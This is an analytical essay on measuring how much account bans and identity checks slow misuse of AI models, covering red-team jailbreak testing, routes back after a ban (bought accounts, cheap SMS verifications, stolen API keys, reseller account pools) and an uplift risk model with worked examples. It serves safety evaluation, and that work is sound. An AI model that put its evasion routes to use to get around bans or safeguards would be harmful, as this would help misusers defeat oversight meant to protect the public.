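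Many other published tests can't measure bans. The jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran on Astra, for example, target the model alone, so there is no account to ban. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes this as a general weakness of current evaluations, which largely concern model-level safeguards and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring after release.

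The GPT-5.6 system card is less clear about testers' accounts. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They used a special connection that behaved like the real product, and they read the safety monitor's reasoning and saw the classifiers' decisions as they happened. The AI Security Institute had similar access and often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI doesn't mention in its description of this work whether it could ban the testers. It describes its enforcement against accounts in a separate passage, which gives no test results.

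OpenAI probably exempted the testers from bans, since it had done so for the institute a year earlier and bans would have disrupted a month of work. In that case, "within hours" refers only to search time, and a misuser who kept losing accounts would need longer. If the testers were working under normal enforcement, the finding would be much more worrying, because the threat of bans would have barely slowed them down.

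## The ban evaluation

How much a ban delays misuse depends on the return time, which is how long a banned user takes to get a working account again. The hypothetical developer in the example safety case measures this in a separate ban evaluation. A second red team tries to regain access after a ban, under the identity checks that real users face. These testers don't need jailbreaks, and nobody grades the assistant's answers to them. For each ban in the main evaluation, the developer adds the return time, in hours, to the tester's score.

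Clymer and colleagues describe the ban evaluation in a few sentences and refer readers to their main red team's rules for the rest. The developer would therefore also pay these testers for succeeding and give them at least the resources and information a novice could get.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Timing starts when the developer bans a tester's account. It is less clear when timing should stop, because the developer may recognise the tester a day after they sign up again and ban the new account. The developer could require the new account to last through a week of ordinary use. A shorter period would be more cautious, since a misuser can get several answers in a day.

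The result also depends on whether the testers had shown ID before the ban, because the developer can't match a new document to a record it never had. If most real misusers are banned before any ID check, a test on people who had all shown ID would make bans look far more effective than they are. The developer should test both people who had shown ID and people who hadn't, and report separately how long each group takes to return.

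Waiting time is harder to count. Suppose a tester spends two hours on an application and then waits ten days for a reviewer. A misuser with a real project might use those ten days for laboratory work that doesn't need the assistant, in which case the ban delayed the project by two hours. If the project can't continue without the assistant, the ban delayed it by ten days. The developer should record both numbers, and the cautious choice is to count only the working hours.

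A single return time may also be too simple a measure for someone who is banned repeatedly. People who rely on friends to open accounts for them will run out of friends to ask, so each return takes longer than the last, while people who buy accounts get faster because they already know a seller. The developer could check this by banning the same testers several times.

### Why one test can serve several models

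The developer has to repeat the main evaluation for each new model, because a jailbreak that works on one may fail on the next. But a banned person faces the same identity check whichever model they want to use, so Clymer and colleagues think the developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks.

That set includes more than the form users fill in. The return time could change if the company accepted different documents, hired another firm to run the check, asked more or fewer users for ID, kept records of banned people for longer, began comparing faces, or made its appeals process more lenient. Even Anthropic's switch from webcams to phones could make an earlier result slightly out of date.

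A result can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Forgery tools improve, account sellers come and go, and governments pass new laws. A new model can indirectly make a result outdated, because a much more capable assistant is likely to attract more buyers and sellers of accounts.

The hypothetical developer repeats its main evaluation continuously after release but not its ban evaluation, which is odd because black markets affect both. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers regularly reassess their safeguards. For bans, this could take little work. One or two testers could repeat the fastest known route every few months, and the developer would need a full test only if the time it took had changed a lot.

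### Routes that testers can't take

The main difficulty with the ban evaluation is that testers can't break the law to get around a ban, as criminals might. An AI company can exempt testers from its own terms of service, but it can't give them permission to forge a passport or use a stolen identity. It may also be unable to authorise some attempts that seem lawful, because another organisation often runs the identity check. If the company relies on login.gov, for example, testers would need the US government's agreement before trying to deceive it.

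Clymer and colleagues fill this gap with experts' estimates of how long the illegal routes would take, which the developer combines with the testers' measurements.

Suppose the fastest lawful route takes testers 12 working hours. Experts estimate that buying an account takes 1 hour: half an hour to find a seller and log in, and half an hour to earn the $10 price at $20 an hour. A cautious developer uses the 1-hour figure because attackers take the fastest route. Averaging the two figures would give 6.5 hours, which greatly overstates the delay for anyone willing to buy an account. Over five bans, the total delay is 5 hours if the attacker buys accounts and 60 hours by the lawful route.

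In this example, the testers' carefully measured 12 hours have no effect on the final estimate, because the developer uses the experts' guess instead. This will happen whenever an illegal route is the fastest, which is probably common, so the quality of the experts' estimates matters more than the quality of the red team.

Even 1 hour may overestimate the time it takes to get a new account. A buyer who expects to lose accounts can buy five at once, spending half an hour finding a seller and two and a half hours earning the money, or 36 minutes per account. A novice in the example safety case may also have savings of nearly $30,000, enough to buy almost 3,000 accounts at this price without earning anything first.

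One hour may also be too short, because some sellers are swindlers, and some novices wouldn't know where to look or would worry that the seller was an undercover police officer. A cautious estimate can ignore these obstacles, but a developer that wants a realistic one would have to ask the experts how common they are.

The developer can partly check the experts' judgment by asking them to predict the lawful return time before the testers start. If the experts predict 30 hours and the testers need 12, the experts probably overestimate how hard it is to get back in, and the developer should suspect that their estimates for illegal routes are too high as well. It should also ask the experts for a range and use the low end.

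Some routes around a ban that sound criminal may be lawful, depending on the country. Clymer and colleagues let their main red team use black markets, and researchers at the University of Cambridge have bought verifications for fake accounts to see whether they worked. A developer should get legal advice on each route, because experts have to guess about any route that testers can't try.

### Is the estimate conservative?

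The safety case includes the claim that "the time-cost of bans is conservatively estimated and accounted for." A conservative estimate here is more likely to understate the delay than to overstate it. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues say that the red team is competent and has the right incentives, for the same reasons as in the main evaluation, and that experts adjust the result for illegal strategies.

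The argument about incentives applies well to the ban evaluation, since a tester whose pay depends on getting back in will try hard whatever the obstacle. The argument about competence is less convincing here, because a highly skilled jailbreaker may be new to getting around identity checks. The ban evaluation should use testers who have investigated fraud or tested banks' identity checks.

The evidence about experts is thin, because Clymer and colleagues don't explain how the experts make the adjustment or how anyone would notice a bad adjustment. The claim is easiest to defend if the developer uses the lowest credible estimate for any route. But if that estimate is only a few minutes, bans add almost nothing to the safety case.

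### Evidence from sellers of shell companies

Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer might find the information it needs in existing studies. The best-known experiments on identity checks concern shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. International rules require firms that sell shell companies to identify the real owner, since criminals can use an untraceable company to hide money.

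In a project called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms follow these rules. They and their assistants posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed thousands of firms, saying they wanted to buy a shell company and asking what identity documents they would need (Sharman 2014, *Global Shell Games*). The firms didn't know they were part of an experiment. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues 2022) compares the first round, which had 7,146 approaches, with a second round a decade later, which had about 5,400.

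| Result of an approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm asked for uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer would have had to approach about 11 firms in the first round, and 10 in the second, to find one that asked for no ID. Findley and colleagues call this number the "Dodgy Shopping Count". If each email takes five minutes, contacting ten firms takes less than an hour. Many countries had tightened their rules between the two rounds, with no visible improvement. The slightly worse second result may not reflect a real change, because the researchers searched for firms differently the second time and some firms had closed.

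These numbers can't be used for AI accounts. A customer who wants a shell company can try thousands of firms until one is careless, while a person banned from Claude has to get past Anthropic's check. The experiment also ended with the firm's reply, so it measured what firms said they would require rather than how long it took to get a company.

The method Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) used in *Anonymous shell companies* is more useful than their numbers. They didn't need forged documents, because they were testing whether firms would ask for documents at all. They point out that a request for confidentiality, lower taxes and limited liability breaks no international standard, and they defend the deception on the grounds that it took up only five to ten minutes of each firm's time and that a survey would probably have produced biased answers. AI companies could test their support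 and appeals staff similarly by having testers ask for an exception to the identity check and recording how often they get one.

The researchers also gave firms randomly chosen customer profiles, some of which suggested corruption or terrorism. The suspicious profiles are relevant because Clymer and colleagues expect that banned users will attract suspicion if they try to return. On the whole, firms treated suspicious customers much like ordinary ones, though Sharman notes that they were warier of terrorist financing. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) likewise found in *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies seeking accounts.

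An automated identity check may spot suspicious users better than a busy clerk would, but the developer should test that. The developer could send returning testers and ordinary applicants through the same check without telling the staff which are which. If both groups pass equally often, the check isn't singling out returning users.

A description of the check is a poor substitute for such a test. Allred and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with countries' official grades for their rules. The grades explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour for the rule on identifying a company's real owner, and almost none for two related rules. Allred and colleagues also think their sample probably makes firms look better than they are, since the firms easiest to find online are also the easiest for the authorities to watch.

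### The price of a fake account

The market for fake accounts also provides real values. Many online platforms text new users a code to check that they have a working phone number, and businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

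The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price of SMS verification for a fake account in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. An identity check can therefore make fake accounts more expensive even when the platform doesn't carry it out.

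The researchers also tested whether the verifications worked. Their attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded only 21% of the time with one big provider but more than 90% with another. The difference was largely due to the type of phone number, since platforms have learned to block many numbers that don't come from a physical SIM card.

Failures make accounts more expensive, but accounts are still cheap. At the American price of $0.26 and a success rate of 21%, a buyer who pays for every failure would spend about $1.24 per success, which someone earning $15 an hour makes in five minutes. A sensible buyer would use the better provider anyway. Even the Japanese price takes only about 20 minutes to earn at that wage.

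This carries over fairly well to AI accounts that require only a phone number. The university's examples are mostly social networks, shops, games and dating apps, so the price of an AI assistant account could be somewhat different, but the same SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. A developer with no stronger check should assume that getting an account takes minutes of work, and that a banned user who returns spends most of that time finding a seller and setting the account up.

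The index is much less informative about checks that require a government ID and a live selfie, which sellers can't reuse as easily as a SIM card. An account that has passed such a check presumably costs more than one verified by text message, but the index doesn't measure the difference.

Changes in the price and supply of verifications could also quickly make a ban evaluation out of date. In the 30 days before national elections, the average price of a verification rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns wanted more accounts. Vendors suspended verifications registered in Russia as of September 2025, after a new Russian law banned registering accounts for third parties. The price increases before elections are too small to affect a return time much, but losing a whole country's supply might.

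### Test orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem similar to that of AI companies, because most customers are legitimate researchers but a few might want to make a pathogen. Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested these companies by placing orders, and report in *Nature Communications* that 36 of 38 shipped DNA fragments that could be used to make the 1918 influenza virus. Fragments from several of the companies would together have been enough for a skilled person to make the virus.

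A test order is better evidence than an email because it follows the process until the goods arrive. A ban evaluation should likewise continue past the identity check until the tester has a working account. But the failure rate of 36 in 38 is little evidence about identity checks. American rules covered complete dangerous sequences but not individual fragments, so a company could know who its customer was and still ship the order. The result is more relevant to misusers who split a project across several AI accounts, because each company saw only part of what the customer was collecting.

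EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design that is closer to a ban evaluation. EBRC, an engineering biology research consortium, planned to test companies in 2024 and 2025 using customers with different attributes and orders with different levels of risk. It wanted to learn how companies screen customers and sequences and how they follow up. By varying the customer and the order separately, such a test can show whether a company's response depends on the customer or only on the order.

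EBRC also planned to consult the companies, law enforcement and national security agencies while designing the test. An AI developer could do the same before a ban evaluation. Agreement with the police and the firm that runs the identity check wouldn't let testers use every illegal route, but it might settle the doubtful cases and reduce testers' risk of arrest.

### What a useful report would contain

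A report on a ban evaluation should begin with the number of testers who got back in, because a return time means little without it. Suppose ten testers have 40 hours each, and three return after 12, 20 and 34 hours. The fastest return took 12 hours, and the average for those three is 22. But including the time spent by the seven who didn't return, the testers spent 346 hours on three returns, or about 115 hours per return. A developer could choose any of these figures for its safety case, and readers can judge the choice only if they see every tester's result.

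If no tester gets back in, the developer still can't conclude that returning is impossible. Even if one person in four could get back in, a group of ten testers would all fail about 6% of the time. The report should therefore state how many testers took part and when they gave up.

The ban evaluation should list the money testers spent separately from their time, so that others can update the estimate when prices change or apply it to someone with more savings. It should also separate the experts' estimates for illegal routes from the measurements, because a return time of 1 hour is stronger evidence if a tester achieved it than if three experts guessed it.

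The report should compare the share of returning users that the company recognised with the share of new users it stopped. If the company stops 40 out of 100 returning testers but also 35 out of 100 honest applicants, most of the 40 probably failed for ordinary reasons, such as a blurry photo. The report should also state when the company recognised people, since catching them at sign-up prevents more misuse than catching them a week later.

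No AI company appears to have published a ban evaluation. OpenAI's description of the AI Security Institute's testing doesn't include how long it took to regain access after a ban, and Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals don't show how many banned people came back with a new account.

Companies have some reason to keep the details of the fastest way back secret, since they would help banned users return. They could publish how long returning takes and leave out the methods. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers use third parties to gather or assess evidence about safeguards, and suggests that they might publish redacted versions of their justifications. An outside assessor could privately examine the routes, including those that only experts could judge, and confirm that the published time is for the fastest one.

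## Combining the two results into one estimate of risk

After both evaluations, the hypothetical developer merges the results into what the AI Security Institute describes as a combined picture of how much the safeguards slow bad actors down. The developer then estimates how much harm remains despite that delay.

### Adding up the time

The developer adds the time lost to bans to each tester's search time:

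time spent evading safeguards = search time + number of bans × return time

Clymer and colleagues fit a smooth trendline to the testers' results and extend it beyond the end of the test, since a real project may take months and need more answers than a tester gets. Clymer and colleagues don't give a formula for extending the trendline, and a poor choice can badly distort the result. Suppose a tester takes 40 hours to get one answer. If every answer is equally hard to get, 30 answers will take 1,200 hours. But if the tester has found a universal jailbreak, the other 29 may take almost no time, for a total close to 40 hours. Clymer and colleagues advise developers that test only occasionally to extend the trendline more cautiously.

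### The uplift model

Experts can sometimes judge the risk without further calculation, for instance when jailbreaking the assistant takes more time than its answers would save. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which uses the time spent evading safeguards to estimate how much extra harm to expect because the assistant is available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift similarly, as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

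| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that people put into an attempt | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without an assistant | Experts on the threat |
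| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the assistant's abilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the assistant's abilities |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | The main evaluation and the ban evaluation |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with safeguards in place | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |

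The uplift U is the difference between two yearly risks, one with the safeguarded assistant and one with no assistant:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Each integral runs from zero to infinity and weights the chance of success after each length of time by the proportion of people who stop at that point. This gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying that chance by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year. The developer compares U with the highest risk it has decided to accept.

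One more equation connects the safeguards to the chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice gets answers to r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, getting the same answers takes E(r) days longer, but once the novice has them, the chance of success is the same as it would have been without safeguards. Safeguards therefore reduce risk only by delaying people, some of whom give up before they have all the answers they need.

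The paper's equation for R(none) contains a misprint, with p_pre where the definitions require p_none. Read literally, it would mean subtracting the risk posed by an assistant without safeguards, so any safeguards that worked at all would produce a negative uplift.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the return time can matter. Suppose there are 20 misuse attempts a year. An attempt has no chance of success until the assistant has answered 30 requests, at one a day, and a 10% chance after that. The time people are willing to keep trying is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after d days is e^(−d/30). Without the assistant, reaching the same point takes 120 days.

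With these numbers, the integral becomes a product. If the work takes d days, the expected number of successes a year is 20 × 0.1 × e^(−d/30), or 2e^(−d/30). The table shows this number for each row, with eight hours of work counted as one day. It leaves out D, which would multiply every row by the same amount.

| Situation | Days needed | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 0.04 | None |
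| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 20 days of jailbreaking, no bans | 50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| The same, plus ten bans at 1 hour each | 51.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus ten bans at 12 hours each | 65 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In the earlier example of a ban evaluation, testers took 12 hours to return by lawful means, and experts thought returning with a bought account would take 1 hour. Ten bans reduce expected successes by 39% if each return takes 12 hours, but by only 4% if each takes 1 hour, even though the company detects just as much misuse in both cases.

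If the developer's limit were 0.25 extra successes a year, it could release the assistant at a return time of 12 hours but not at 1 hour. The break-even return time is about 6.6 hours. The decision would then depend on whether the developer believes its testers or its experts.

In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues count a project as an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it. The example also includes shorter attempts, and 37% of the people in it give up before that point. If all 20 attempts lasted at least two weeks, every figure for successes would be about 60% higher, but the percentage reductions from bans would stay the same.

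### When the hours don't add up so simply

Multiplying the number of bans by one return time assumes that returning takes as long after the tenth ban as after the first. If the first return takes 12 hours and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten returns take about 24 hours in total instead of 120. Expected successes rise from 0.23 to 0.34, and the bans lose most of their value. If each return instead takes three hours longer than the last, expected successes fall to 0.13.

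Some misusers may never have to replace an account themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which had more than 20,000. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. The buyers it describes are AI labs that want to copy Claude's abilities, not novices, but a novice who found a similar service would also lose very little time to bans. If the developer counted 12 hours of delay for each of thousands of bans on such a network, it would greatly overestimate how much time the people using it had lost.

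Very long return times cause a different problem by making the formula give a negative uplift, as if releasing the assistant had prevented attacks. If each of the ten returns in the example takes two weeks, the project takes 190 days, longer than the 120 days needed without the assistant. The uplift is negative because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes. A sensible misuser would stop using the assistant, so the developer should treat a negative uplift as zero.

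The number of bans also depends on the return time, because both testers and misusers are more careful when returning after a ban takes longer. The sum is therefore reliable only if the ban evaluation was done first and the testers knew its result.

The sum is also accurate only if evasion and the rest of the project happen one after the other. A novice could perhaps look for jailbreaks, or wait for a new account, while a culture grows in the laboratory. If the two overlapped completely in the case with 12-hour returns, the project would take 35 days instead of 65, and expected successes would be 0.62 instead of 0.23. Complete overlap is unlikely because later steps depend on earlier answers, but adding the two times in full makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. A developer that wants a cautious estimate should therefore ask experts how much of the work can continue without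 the assistant.

### Effects other than delay

Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Their estimate therefore counts only the hours needed to replace a banned account, even if the ban frightens someone into stopping. The assumption leaves out one of Redwood Research's two reasons for proposing a passport check, which was to make it possible to prosecute would-be bioterrorists.

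Fear of the police could easily matter more than delay. Suppose it makes one in ten people give up at each ban. About 35% would remain after ten bans, and expected successes would fall from 0.38 to 0.13 even if a new account took no time to get. If nobody gave up but each of the ten returns took 12 hours, expected successes would fall only to 0.23. Leaving fear out of the estimate is cautious because it overstates the risk. However, a developer that compared identity checks by this estimate alone would give no credit to a check that was quick to evade but made people easy to trace.

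In principle, the developer could account for fear of arrest by reducing a, the number of attempts, or by shortening the time people are willing to continue. But it would struggle to find good values for either, since paid testers have permission and little reason to fear arrest.

Other omissions make the estimated risk too low. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. The uplift model covers speed well but uses the same number of attempts and damage per success with and without the assistant. If a capable assistant encouraged twice as many people to try, R(post) in the case with 12-hour returns would double to 0.46. The uplift would more than double, from 0.19 to 0.42, because the baseline would stay the same.

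The choice of baseline also affects the result. Clymer and colleagues define R(none) as the risk with no AI assistant. A company might prefer a baseline in which its competitors' assistants are still available. If one of those took 20 days to jailbreak and its maker banned nobody, the baseline in the example would be 0.38, and the company could claim that its own assistant added no risk. Every other company could make the same claim, even if their assistants together had raised the risk tenfold. A baseline with no assistants avoids this, although it makes each company answer for some harm that would have happened without its product.

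### Layers that fail together

A jailbreak that raises no flags leads to no bans, so even a return time of a year would add nothing to the sum. The same is true when someone splits a project into questions that all look harmless.

Averages can hide differences between misusers that affect the risk. Suppose half of all misusers find a quiet jailbreak after five days and never lose an account, while the other half search for 35 days and lose 20 accounts. The averages are still 20 days and ten bans, as in the worked example. But with a return time of 12 hours, expected successes are 0.35 a year instead of 0.23, and nearly all of them come from the half that never loses an account.

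To avoid this mistake, the developer has to keep the differences between testers when it combines their results. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a random variable.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much shared failures can matter with an example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, using ten is no better than using one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that simple ways of combining probabilities in a safety case often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

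*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, one at a time with the same 100 harmful requests, and found that 47.3% of the requests got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57.3% got through. The best single safeguard let through 64.7%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

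Alotaibi and Ahmed trace much of the overlap to the requests themselves. Some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, and this accounted for 71% of the correlation between most pairs of safeguards. Bans may have a similar weakness, since classifiers are probably less likely to flag a request that looks harmless enough for the assistant to answer readily. However, the experiment didn't include bans, and several of its safeguards blocked almost nothing, so its percentages are weak evidence about the products of large AI companies.

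Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing refusals, classifiers and flags together in the main evaluation. Only the return time comes from a different group of testers, so the results can't show whether people who are good at jailbreaking are also quick to replace an account. That seems likely for people who buy jailbreaks and accounts from the same black market. If so, the misusers who need the least search time also lose the least time per ban, and using a single return time for everyone makes the risk estimate too low.

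An identity check relies on different evidence from the safeguards that read text. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) points out that a trusted credential adds information that is hard to copy. Anyone can reuse the wording of a successful jailbreak, but that wording won't get them through a passport check. The same trick is therefore less likely to defeat both layers, provided that something has raised a flag first. Anthropic's offline classifiers give it a second chance to raise one, but this helps only if they don't miss the same jailbreaks as the real-time classifiers.

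### A toy model with uncertain inputs

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. They advise caution if a safety case's conclusion depends heavily on the details of the calculation.

It does in the worked example. The next table varies only the average time people are willing to continue, and gives the uplift, measured in extra successes per year.

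| Average willingness to continue | No bans | Ten bans at 1 hour | Ten bans at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 30 days | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 60 days | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

At a return time of 12 hours, the uplift is about 16 times higher if people are willing to continue for an average of 60 days than if the average is 15. If the average is 30 days, cutting the return time from 12 hours to 1 hour less than doubles the uplift. The developer can measure at least part of the return time with testers, but it has no comparable way to measure how long a would-be terrorist will persist. Even a careful ban evaluation may therefore reduce the uncertainty in the final estimate only slightly.

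Other researchers have faced the same lack of evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies expected-harm modelling to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The researchers could use public incident data for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a quantitative floor. Murray and colleagues give each input a range instead of a single value, then run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. A developer that did this would get a range for the uplift and could see how often it exceeded the limit in the simulations.

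The developer can't quickly correct these estimates from experience, because successful attacks are rare. If attacks in the worked example occur independently, the chance of a year without a successful one is 79% when 0.23 successes are expected per year and 70% when 0.36 are expected. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing from such a year about whether a banned user needs 12 hours or 1 hour to return. Even with no safeguards, there is a 48% chance that the first year would pass without a successful attack.

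The developer can deal with uncertainty by choosing cautious values, but the effects of these choices compound. If it doubles its estimates of the number of attempts and the chance of success, and assumes that people continue for 60 days on average, the estimated uplift with 12-hour returns rises from 0.19 to about 1.6 a year, even though each choice may be defensible on its own. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

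Despite all this, Clymer and colleagues believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer has to decide whether to release its assistant with or without a calculation, and without one, its guesses about attackers would still influence the decision but would be harder for others to see. Clymer and colleagues have put an interactive version of their model online so that people can try different values. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make it easier to find where experts disagree and to notice when a prediction was wrong, since a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to check than a forecast of a "significant" one. Regulators can also set numerical limits, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

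The uplift model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating absolute risk. When the developer compares R(post) under two identity checks, the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out, so the developer can be badly wrong about both and still choose the better check. If people are willing to continue for 30 days on average, raising the return time from zero to 12 hours reduces R(post) by 39%, whether there are two attempts a year or 2,000. The reduction would be 22% if the average were 60 days and 63% if it were 15, but the longer return time is better in every case. To show that the remaining risk is below a fixed limit, however, the developer needs good values for all the inputs.

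## Checking the estimate after release

A risk estimate starts to go out of date as soon as the developer releases the assistant. A red team may have a few dozen members, while a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will look for jailbreaks and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues point out that these people can raise the risk without being misusers themselves, because a novice who could never have found a universal jailbreak can copy one from the internet.

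The hypothetical developer follows three policies to keep the risk below its limit. First, it tests the assistant before release and releases it only if the estimated risk is low enough. Second, it keeps testing for as long as the assistant is available. Red-team members can spend months searching for jailbreaks and can watch the internet for new ones. Third, if the developer predicts from a test that the risk will exceed the limit, it improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to correct the problem within one month.

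Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. It stands for a cautious estimate of how long a developer would need to notice and fix a problem. They suggest running drills before release. A month isn't unrealistic. In June 2026 Anthropic took 19 days to switch off Fable 5, train a new classifier and bring the model back, though it did so under a government order.

Clymer and colleagues give two different starting points for the month. Their outline of the safety case starts it when the developer sees the risk rising toward the limit, but the full version starts it when the risk is already above the limit, which would allow up to a month of excessive risk. The earlier start fits the rest of their argument better, because the developer also has to forecast the worst risk that could arise over the following month. Suppose the limit is 0.25 extra successful attacks a year. If today's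 estimate is 0.19 but the forecast for a month from now is 0.30, the developer has to act today.

### A simulated jailbreak

To make this forecast, the developer simulates a worst case in which a universal jailbreak appears and the developer can't patch it. In each run, novices start projects at random times and progress slowly because of the safeguards. On a chosen day the safeguards stop working, and the novices continue at the speed they would have had without safeguards. The developer repeats the simulation many times and records how often projects succeed before and after that day.

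In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk rises after the jailbreak appears and levels off at a higher value, but it takes three months to cross the limit, presumably because a project takes a novice months even with unrestricted help. A developer that reacts within one month would therefore have time to spare, even if it could only restrict access.

The simulation cautiously assumes that, after the jailbreak, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. It also assumes that a novice's further progress depends only on how far they have got and which assistant they use, so someone halfway through a project continues from that point. The published pseudo-code seems to count this earlier progress twice, which would overstate the risk. Finally, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. This is more doubtful, because news of a jailbreak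 could attract people who had never considered misuse.

The three-month estimate also depends heavily on its inputs, which are only examples. The uplift model's worked example gives a much less reassuring result. In it, a project needs 30 answers and takes 65 days when each of ten bans causes a 12-hour delay, or 30 days without safeguards. If the delays are spread evenly, a novice gets an answer about every two days. Once the jailbreak appears, everyone already at work gets one a day, so people finish projects 2.2 times as often from that day on.

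Expected successes in the first 30 days are then about 0.08, compared with 0.02 in an ordinary month. The yearly rate immediately passes the limit of 0.25 extra successes, so a one-month deadline would be too long. The danger in that first month comes from people who were already partway through when the safeguards failed, because newcomers need 30 days to finish. A developer should therefore run the simulation with its own inputs before setting a deadline.

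### Harms that take hours

No simulation can make the one-month limit adequate if someone can do serious damage within days of getting a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats as an open question.

Attacks on computer systems often move that fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. In one case they went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another, they used one stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A different group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

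Even the hypothetical developer's daily patching would be too slow for the fastest attacks. A ban within minutes could still limit the damage, but otherwise refusals and real-time classifiers have to stop the attack. For such harms, the developer can't rely on correcting its estimate later, so the estimate has to be right before release.

### When an account doesn't stand for one person

The ban evaluation treats a banned user as one person who loses one account and has to get another. Many of the misusers Anthropic describes don't fit this pattern. The table compares four of Anthropic's cases with that of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 after OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account.

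| Case | What the company detected | How long the misuse lasted | What the company shut down | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Break-ins and data theft | About three weeks on one stolen key | Accounts linked to the group | Unclear |
| Lone political hacker | Attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | A month, on stolen keys | The campaign | Unclear |
| Virology platform | A grant application for risky virus research | Unclear | All linked accounts and relay networks | Within days |
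| Alibaba | Mass copying of Claude's reasoning | May to July 2026, at least | A pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Quickly, through a second pool |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker | Conversations about gun violence | Unclear before the ban | One account | Soon, for about eight months |

### Stolen keys

The keys in the first two cases are API keys, codes that let a program use a customer's account. According to Anthropic, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole them from customers' systems and never broke into Anthropic's own. The affiliates used one key to attack further targets, including a French retail chain, and to continue work on a shop for selling stolen payment cards.

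Misuse through a stolen key appears under the name of the key's owner. If the company bans the account, it punishes the victim, while the thief only has to find another key. An identity check doesn't help either, since the owner would pass it. Cancelling the key and warning the owner is better, because the thief still loses access to the key and the customer keeps a working account.

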